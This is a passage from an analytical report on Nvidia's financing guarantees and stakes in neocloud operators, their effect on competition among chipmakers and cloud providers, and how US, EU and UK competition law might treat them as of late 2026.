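The resignation did not cancel any of Nvidia's signed guarantees, which bind the company whoever runs it. A lender with a signed guarantee depends on Nvidia's ability to pay, and Nvidia had just earned $65 billion in a quarter. A neocloud hoping for a new guarantee had more reason to worry because Nvidia can decline, so Kaiser's warning applies mainly to new deals.

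Share prices give only weak evidence of what lenders thought. CoreWeave fell about 9% on November 12, but it had risen 25% the day before, so it was still about 14% higher than two days earlier. Nebius fell 16%, though it also gave a disappointing forecast that day. A better test would be to compare the rates on new Nvidia-backed loans before and after the resignation. The resignation cannot have caused IREN's spending cut, which IREN announced a week earlier.

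Nvidia had also begun pulling back while Huang was still in charge. The Wall Street Journal's reporting, which Dina (2026), in *‘I don’t even need you guys’*, summarizes, describes this sequence:

- About a month after Nvidia announced its financing program in July, Huang and Kress began to question the return on some deals.
- In August, Nvidia reduced its commitment to OpenAI's Ohio lease after Kress became skeptical of it.
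- By the end of August, Nvidia had paused some deals in progress. Huang had asked staff for a way to judge whether guarantees for smaller companies were worth it.
- In October, Huang told neocloud executives in Berlin to get paid upfront by their customers.

The Journal also reported that Huang had told his finance team that big cloud companies planned to use other chips, which left Nvidia with more wafers and memory than it needed. This is hard to reconcile with Kress's public statements that supply was limiting sales. Both could be true of different products or years, but the report makes the shortage look less certain than Nvidia's forecasts do.

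The pullback was only partial. In October, *Huang* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia was in talks to back Firmus, a neocloud that had failed to list its shares. Nvidia's guarantees outside Ohio also grew by about $9.5 billion in the quarter to October 25. Over the same period, its commitments to neoclouds fell from $36 billion to $32 billion, according to AsiaOne's *'Business as usual'* (2026). Almost none of that money was due yet, so payments don't explain the fall. Other customers may have taken the capacity, or Nvidia may have cut or canceled some commitments. If most of the new guarantees were for neoclouds, Nvidia's total support for them rose.

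### Kress's policy so far

On the November 17 earnings call, Kress promised to be "disciplined in how we commit capital". Nvidia also specified that its neocloud commitments start only once the partner has secured financing and the capacity is working. Nvidia can reduce or cancel them if that takes too long. Asked whether this was a change, Kress said it was not new and that Nvidia had not changed anything.

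These conditions matter to lenders even if they are old. Nvidia's commitment protects the lender only after the neocloud has built the site. Until then, the lender bears the risk of delay, and the neocloud could also lose its price floor if the delay is long enough. IREN recently fell a month or two behind schedule, which shows how easily delays happen, though its contract with Nvidia may have different terms.

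Lenders on existing deals presumably knew this already because they could read the contracts, but shareholders and companies still looking for support may not have. Technopolis News suggests that a more selective Nvidia could tighten credit for neoclouds, which is plausible but still a forecast.

Nvidia has so far made its known cuts under Huang, and Kress has announced no new rule. The Journal says start-ups that counted on Nvidia expect a larger pullback, and The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint* identifies two neoclouds whose plans depend on what Kress decides. The first clear evidence of a new policy would be Kress turning them down or signing only on much stricter terms.

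Neoclouds that can't get Nvidia's support will probably have to borrow at about 9%, as IREN did in August, or persuade customers to pay in advance. Both are possible while computing is scarce, but a young neocloud without IREN's land, power and customers would find either much harder.

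## Effects on competition among chipmakers and cloud providers

Nvidia's financing affects competition in cloud computing, where it mostly supplies and finances the competing companies, and in AI chips, where it is the dominant seller. A neocloud that can borrow at a lower rate because of Nvidia's backing can charge less than one that pays 9%. A chipmaker that can't offer its customers similar backing has to make up the difference with better or cheaper chips.

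### Nvidia's share of the chip market

Nvidia has about 90% of the market for AI accelerators, meaning GPUs and other chips built for AI work, according to Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026). Huxiu does not explain how it measured this, but revenue figures also show Nvidia far ahead of AMD. AMD's data center business took in $6.7 billion in its latest quarter, compared with $89.0 billion for Nvidia's in the quarter to July. AMD had 7% of the two companies' combined data center sales, and some of its share came from general-purpose processors. AMD's data center revenue had more than doubled in a year, but so had Nvidia's, which grew 117%.

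Comparisons of chip sales largely leave out Google's own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), because Google has mostly used them in its own data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Nvidia's share of all installed capacity is therefore probably well below 90%. These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their rated speed, and most of its ranges span a factor of about two.

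The 90% figure is still more useful to a neocloud deciding what to buy, since neoclouds could not buy TPUs until recently. In *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, Chen (2026) reports that Nvidia is also extending its lead in inference, the running of finished models, where rivals had hoped to do better than in training.

With a share that high, the main concern is foreclosure, which in competition law means cutting rivals off from the customers or supplies they need. Nvidia's deals could do this by reserving sites for its chips, tying up scarce electric power, or taking up the memory and factory capacity that every chipmaker uses.

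### Sites reserved for Nvidia's chips

The Ohio campus deal is the only one with an announced exclusivity term. It covers 4.25 GW, and the campus will host almost only Nvidia equipment. At $40 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia's October-quarter data center revenue is equivalent to about 11 GW a year. The campus would therefore take less than five months of sales at the current rate, spread over several years of construction. OpenAI, the campus's customer, remains free to use other chips elsewhere. It has agreed to install 6 GW of AMD chips, and Huxiu reports that it is developing its own chip with Broadcom.

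IREN and CoreWeave announced no such restriction. IREN's plan to align its sites with DSX has no minimum, and CoreWeave's promise to adopt several generations of Nvidia products early does not stop it from buying AMD's. But converting a building designed around Nvidia's racks, cooling and networking would cost money, and an operator that has trained its staff on one system has another reason to stay with it.

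Nvidia's right to buy IREN shares at $70 vests as IREN puts Nvidia GPUs into service, so IREN faces no penalty under it for choosing another chipmaker. If IREN installed AMD chips instead, Nvidia could buy fewer shares, and IREN's other shareholders would keep more of any large gain in the share price.

Informal pressure is harder to rule out. A neocloud that hopes for a guarantee from Nvidia, or for early delivery during a shortage, may decide not to order from AMD even though no contract forbids it. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this because the only sign would be the absence of an order.

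### Power tied up for years

Nvidia can also benefit from securing good sites before its rivals do. Securing a site often takes two or three years, so a rival that starts looking at the end of 2026 may not have a working site until 2029. In its July-quarter filing, Nvidia said it would concentrate on "exceptional sites" and secure them the way it secures parts from its suppliers.

The headline plans make this look more restrictive than it is. CoreWeave's and IREN's plans come to about 10 GW, but neither company has publicly bound that power to Nvidia. The firmer commitments are smaller:

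- the Ohio campus, at 4.25 GW
- the $20 billion of leases that Nvidia plans to hand over, which would cover very roughly 0.8 to 1 GW if the rent just paid off a loan for the buildings
- the AI cloud agreements, at about 0.7 GW in their largest year

Together these come to about 6 GW, equivalent to a little over half a year of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia will presumably pass the leased buildings to companies that use its chips.

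Nvidia's deals are unlikely to hurt Google and Amazon much because they find their own sites, and Nvidia expects its largest cloud customers to keep doing so. AMD and the chip start-ups are more exposed because they depend on other companies to house their products. However, a site that exists only because of Nvidia's support takes nothing from AMD, and the Ohio campus will bring its own new power generation. The deals would do more harm if Nvidia's money went mainly into sites that already had power and could have found another tenant.

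### Memory and manufacturing capacity

Every AI chipmaker needs fast memory and space in a few advanced factories. Nvidia's commitments to buy these have grown nearly eightfold in a year:

| End of quarter | Supply commitments |
| --- | --- |
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

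The two earliest figures come from Fortune (2026), and the latest comes from Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. Jon Peddie Research quotes Kress as attributing the jump in the July quarter primarily to memory. Around the same time, Nvidia disclosed a multiyear memory technology agreement with the Korean manufacturer SK hynix, as Verdict reports.

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make in large volumes. If Nvidia has already booked much of their output for 2028, AMD and Google will have to pay more or make fewer chips, even if every neocloud wants to buy from them. Nvidia's supply commitments could therefore hurt rivals more than any of its deals with neoclouds.

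Tom's Hardware argues in *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* that Nvidia's procurement "effectively denies its rivals access to sufficient production capacity" at TSMC and other contractors. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the most advanced chips for Nvidia and most of its competitors.

Most of the article's $530 billion is Nvidia's orders from suppliers, not financial guarantees. Two days later, Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, gave a total of $540 billion, which matches the sum of $390 billion of supply commitments, $118 billion of guarantees and $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds. The first article also reports that supply commitments rose by almost $250 billion in one quarter, but the largest rise Nvidia has reported is $160 billion.

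Nvidia appears to be ordering the supplies it needs to meet expected sales. As of July, it had committed to spend $87 billion on supplies in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and only $12 billion after that. At its October-quarter rate, Nvidia spends about $117 billion a year on making its products, and management expects sales to grow by 75% next fiscal year, so it would need more than it had ordered for fiscal 2028. Total commitments were larger in October, at $390 billion, but that is still only a little over three years of production costs at the current rate.

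The best evidence on the other side is The Wall Street Journal's report that Huang privately expected to have too many wafers and too much memory. If the report is right, Nvidia has reserved capacity that AMD or Google could have used. Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of its agreements to reserve capacity before it places firm orders. This would let it release capacity it doesn't need, but it also makes it less costly to reserve too much.

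Large commitments can also increase supply, because a memory maker is more likely to build a new factory if it has a buyer. New factories take years to build, so rivals could face tighter supply well before they benefit. AMD's growth suggests that it was still getting a lot of capacity in mid-2026. Most of Nvidia's commitments are newer than the chips AMD was selling then, so their effect on AMD should be clearer in 2027 and 2028.

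### AMD's warrants and customer finance

AMD uses many of the same financial tools as Nvidia, but it gives warrants to its customers. Under a 2025 agreement, OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as it installs AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets. Meta received similar rights in February 2026. IREN, by contrast, buys chips from Nvidia and gave Nvidia a right to IREN shares, which shows how much more bargaining power Nvidia has than AMD.

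AMD also offers to rent back some cloud companies' unsold capacity, but it can't match the scale of Nvidia's support. Nvidia's profit in one quarter is almost ten times AMD's data center revenue, so lenders will accept a much larger guarantee from Nvidia.

A rival can offset some of this advantage by charging less. In the earlier example of a 100 MW data center, Nvidia's lease guarantee was worth about 7% of the price of the computers. Huxiu puts Nvidia's margin at 75%, about 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's. A competitor with a 55% margin that cuts its price by 7% gives up about an eighth of its gross profit. It would still make plenty of money on each chip, but it loses that eighth on every sale, while Nvidia pays only if a tenant defaults. Nvidia's guarantees therefore put rivals at a disadvantage, but on these numbers they are not enough to drive out a rival with good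 chips.

Neoclouds buy chips from more than one company. Crusoe, in which Nvidia has invested, also rents out AMD chips, so an Nvidia stake does not always stop a neocloud from buying from AMD.

### Google's and Amazon's chips

Google is probably a more serious rival to Nvidia than AMD is, and in 2026 it began selling TPUs to other companies. According to Stratechery, SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 20% of the TPUs shipped from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic. That share excludes the hundreds of thousands of TPUs that Anthropic already rents from Google. Amazon also sells its own AI chips to outside customers.

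Stratechery considers Google's TPUs likely to be cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs, even if Nvidia's are better. A builder short of capital may care more about a lower purchase price than about efficiency. For years, Anthropic has not depended on CUDA, the Nvidia software that makes switching inconvenient for many developers, and OpenAI is becoming less dependent on it for inference. According to Stratechery, Nvidia is using its credit to respond to Google and Amazon. If so, its guarantees would be a sign that competition is working, because they give customers cheaper financing.

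Google's guarantee of a neocloud's lease at Lake Mariner supports this view. If vendor finance shuts out rivals, Google and Nvidia are both shutting them out, though Nvidia starts with a much larger market share.

Competition had not yet reduced Nvidia's reported margin, which was 74.8% in the October quarter and 75.0% in the quarter before. The margin is weaker evidence of Nvidia's competitive strength than it looks, because Nvidia's guarantees don't reduce it. Huxiu reports that potential rivals admit they lack scale, and that Google and Amazon still spend most of their capital budgets on Nvidia's products. About 150 companies are working on more than 200 AI chip designs, but a design needs much more work before it becomes a product that a neocloud can order by the thousand.

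### Cerebras becomes a customer

On December 1, 2026, one of the better-known chip start-ups agreed to buy from Nvidia. Cerebras makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, the disk that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA and Cerebras Strike a Multiyear Deal to Power Agentic AI Inference* (2026) describes a multiyear agreement under which the companies' machines split the work of answering a user:

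1. Nvidia's GB300 systems read and process the prompt.
2. Cerebras's CS-3 systems take over the rest of the work.
3. Nvidia's Dynamo software decides which machine does what.

The companies have begun installing the combined systems in customers' data centers and plan to add Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems in 2027. Cerebras will also adopt NVLink Fusion, which connects other companies' chips to Nvidia's, and MGX, Nvidia's modular server design.

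The deal gives Cerebras access to data centers that already use Nvidia equipment. Customers no longer have to choose between the two companies, which should help a small chipmaker. But Cerebras used to offer a full alternative to GPUs, and in these combined systems each Cerebras sale also brings Nvidia a sale. Cerebras will also depend on Nvidia's software to send it work. The companies did not announce any commitment by Cerebras to stop selling its machines separately, so the deal doesn't remove it as a competitor.

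Nvidia made a different arrangement with Groq, another start-up with a fast inference chip. It took a non-exclusive license to Groq's technology and paid the company $2.9 billion in the six months to July. Nvidia now sells systems under the Groq name. Within about a year, two of the companies best placed to challenge Nvidia in inference have tied part of their business to it. This probably makes Nvidia's products better, but it leaves buyers with fewer fully independent alternatives.

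### New cloud competitors or chosen winners

Market shares in cloud computing depend heavily on which services are counted. Industry estimates for late 2025 put Amazon at a little under 30% of worldwide sales of general cloud services, Microsoft at about 20% and Google at about 13%. Those sales include storage, databases and many other services that neoclouds barely offer. Google's share has probably risen since then because its cloud revenue has grown quickly.

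Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures are more closely related to the neoclouds' business, but they don't measure shares of cloud sales, because Meta and Google use much of their capacity themselves.

Nvidia can fairly claim to be creating competitors for these companies. Kress expected neocloud capacity to more than double during 2026, and IREN built a sizable AI business within a year. A start-up that needs GPUs can rent them from more companies than it could in 2023.

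The ownership figures weaken the claim. Hyperscalers increased their share during 2024 and 2025, even though neoclouds were growing quickly. Nvidia's largest commitments to neoclouds came after that, so they could still reverse the trend. Neoclouds also do much of their work for hyperscalers. When IREN rents capacity to Microsoft, for example, it can't also use that capacity to compete with Microsoft for other customers. The AI cloud agreements should help competition more, since they are meant for neoclouds that serve start-ups, enterprises and governments.

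Critics can reply that Nvidia decides which neoclouds succeed. In the SemiAnalysis model, a neocloud that borrows at 5.6% could charge about 10% less than one that borrows at 10% and still earn the same margin. Nvidia's backing is unlikely to close the whole gap in borrowing rates, but closing even half of it would be a large advantage, because neoclouds all rent out the same chips.

Early delivery can be just as valuable. Suppose a neocloud gets 10,000 GB300 chips three months before a competitor and rents them all out at the one-year price of $6.75 per chip per hour. It takes in about $148 million before the competitor earns anything, and it may sign the best customers for a year or more. Nvidia has not published rules for allocating scarce chips or for choosing the neoclouds it supports.

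Nvidia's shareholdings give it a reason to favor some neoclouds over others, but not a strong one. At $4 an hour and a pre-tax margin of 14.8%, a chip in constant use earns a neocloud about $26,000 in pre-tax profit over five years. If Nvidia owns 11% of the company, its share of that profit is less than $3,000. Nvidia makes about $60,000 in gross profit from selling a Rubin chip to any customer. It therefore gains much more from selling another chip than from directing one to CoreWeave, unless it also collects a share of the neocloud's revenue.

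IREN has raised its largest loans without Nvidia's help, so Nvidia is not the only company deciding which neoclouds get funded. But if a young neocloud has no customer like Microsoft, Nvidia's decision to back it or not could determine whether it gets built.

Both claims about the cloud market are therefore partly right. Nvidia's support adds cloud companies that don't design their own chips, which can make cloud computing more competitive and Nvidia's position in chips harder to challenge.

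### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often summarize market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). They square each company's percentage share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is close to zero in a market with thousands of tiny companies and 10,000 in a monopoly. Squaring gives large companies much more weight than small ones.

In a simplified cloud market, Amazon has 30%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, while ten smaller companies have 3.7% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares, is 900 + 400 + 169 + 137, or about 1,606. If Amazon bought one of the small companies, the index would rise by 2 × 30 × 3.7, or 222, to 1,828. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, US authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800, as this one would.

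If Nvidia instead bought 11% of each of the ten small companies, the HHI would stay at 1,606 because no company's share of cloud sales would change. But Nvidia would profit from all ten, might learn about their plans, and could decide which of them got the next generation of chips first. The index doesn't measure any of this. Economists have developed a modified version that measures how an investor's stakes in competing companies might reduce competition among them, but it still leaves out the investor's power as their supplier.

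The index is more informative for chips, where the result hardly depends on how one defines the market. A 90% share contributes 8,100 by itself. A broader definition would include chips Google and Amazon make for themselves. If, for illustration, the shares were then 60% for Nvidia, 20% for Google, 10% for Amazon and 5% each for AMD and Huawei, the HHI would be 4,150, still more than twice the threshold.

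### What merger law covers

US antitrust law can apply to small stakes because Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids buying any part of a company's shares if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. The closest precedent is from 1957, when the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over its 23% stake in General Motors, to which it sold paint and fabrics. Du Pont had bought the shares about 30 years before the government sued, so Nvidia's stakes could also be challenged long after it buys them.

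The law makes an exception for investors that buy shares solely as an investment and don't use them to reduce competition. A separate US rule requires companies to notify the authorities before share purchases worth more than roughly $130 million, but exempts passive investors that hold up to 10% of the votes. Nvidia owns 10% to 12% of CoreWeave, but its share of the votes could be below 10% because CoreWeave's insiders hold shares with extra votes. Nvidia would still have to show that it was passive, which is harder for a supplier that signed a collaboration framework on the same day. These notifications are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Nvidia made one.

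Under the same rule, a company usually doesn't have to notify anyone when it receives a warrant, only when it exercises one. This is consistent with the regulatory conditions on Nvidia's right to buy IREN shares. If IREN has about 400 million shares, buying 30 million new ones would give Nvidia about 7% of the company, so it might be able to use the passive exemption even when it exercises that right.

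Under the narrower EU merger rules, the European Commission can review a deal only if it gives the buyer control, meaning decisive influence over the other company. A stake of 10 to 12 percent rarely gives control, and an option to buy shares normally counts only if a binding agreement means the holder will exercise it soon. Some member states go further. Germany, for example, can review a stake below 25 percent if it gives the buyer competitively significant influence.

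The UK's test falls between the two. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a stake that gives the buyer "material influence" over policy, if the companies also meet UK tests of size or market share. It may examine any holding above 15%, and occasionally smaller ones when the buyer has other sources of influence. Nvidia's role as supplier, customer and guarantor to lenders could count as such a source. But the CMA examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024 and 2025, and opened no full merger investigation.

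| | US | EU | UK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave shares | Authorities can challenge them; notification depends on votes and intent | Probably outside merger review | Possible only if other ties add enough influence |
| IREN right | Normally no notification until Nvidia buys | Probably outside merger review | Unlikely before Nvidia buys |
| Ohio exclusivity | Exclusive-dealing law | Only if it affects EU markets | Only if it affects UK markets |

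Nvidia faced far more resistance when it tried to buy all of the chip designer Arm. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the purchase, and Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022. Minority stakes, warrants and nonexclusive licenses like the one with Groq attract less automatic scrutiny, whether or not Nvidia chose them for that reason.

### What exclusive-dealing law covers

A contract can break competition law even if it involves no purchase of shares. In the US, Section 3 of the Clayton Act covers sales of goods on the condition that the buyer avoid a competitor's goods, and the Sherman Act covers a wider range of agreements and abuses by monopolists. Nvidia obtained the Ohio term in return for a guarantee, so the Sherman Act may be more applicable.

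Courts mainly ask how much of the market a contract closes to rivals. In 1961, the Supreme Court allowed a power company to buy all the coal for a plant from one supplier for 20 years, because this affected less than 1% of the relevant coal market. The Ohio leases also last 20 years. If SB Energy finished one of nine equal phases a year, the campus would take a little under 0.5 GW of new chips annually, about 4% of Nvidia's current sales. Courts have usually looked for a share closer to 40% before ruling against a contract, though they can accept less when the seller is a monopolist. One campus is unlikely to close off enough of the market to be illegal, but dozens of similar contracts could.

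In the EU, a company with 90% of a market would almost certainly count as dominant, and a dominant company may not use exclusive terms or loyalty payments to shut out rivals. UK law has a similar ban. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 over rebates to computer makers. EU courts later threw out the fine because the Commission had not properly shown that the rebates could exclude an equally efficient competitor, and that decision became final in 2024. Nvidia's guarantees would be hard to attack under that test if a rival could match them with a 7% price cut and remain profitable.

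The supply commitments are harder to challenge than exclusive sites because a company is normally allowed to buy the parts it needs, even in huge quantities. A competition authority would probably have to show that Nvidia bought capacity it did not need or got suppliers to refuse its rivals, and the public figures don't establish either.

### Inquiries up to December 2026

No competition authority is known to have opened a case or issued a ruling specifically about Nvidia's deals with neoclouds. In its July-quarter filing, however, Nvidia disclosed broad requests for information from authorities in the EU, the US, the UK, China and South Korea. The requests covered its GPU sales, its efforts to allocate supply, its investments in companies that develop AI models, and its agreements with customers, suppliers and partners. Those agreements could include the CoreWeave, IREN and Ohio deals. Nvidia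 expects more requests, but an authority can gather information for years without bringing a case.

The French competition authority is asking whether gaming GPUs and data center GPUs are separate kinds of product. The distinction matters because a company's market share depends on which products are counted. Nvidia raised the matter mainly because the answer could affect export controls on its gaming chips.

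China has gone furthest, though over a different deal. In September 2025, its regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions under which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Nvidia says the finding is based on its compliance with US export controls, which required it to offer weaker products to Chinese customers. Nvidia could face fines or restrictions on its networking business. The SEC's investigation concerns accounting rather than competition, but it could reveal contract terms relevant to competition authorities.
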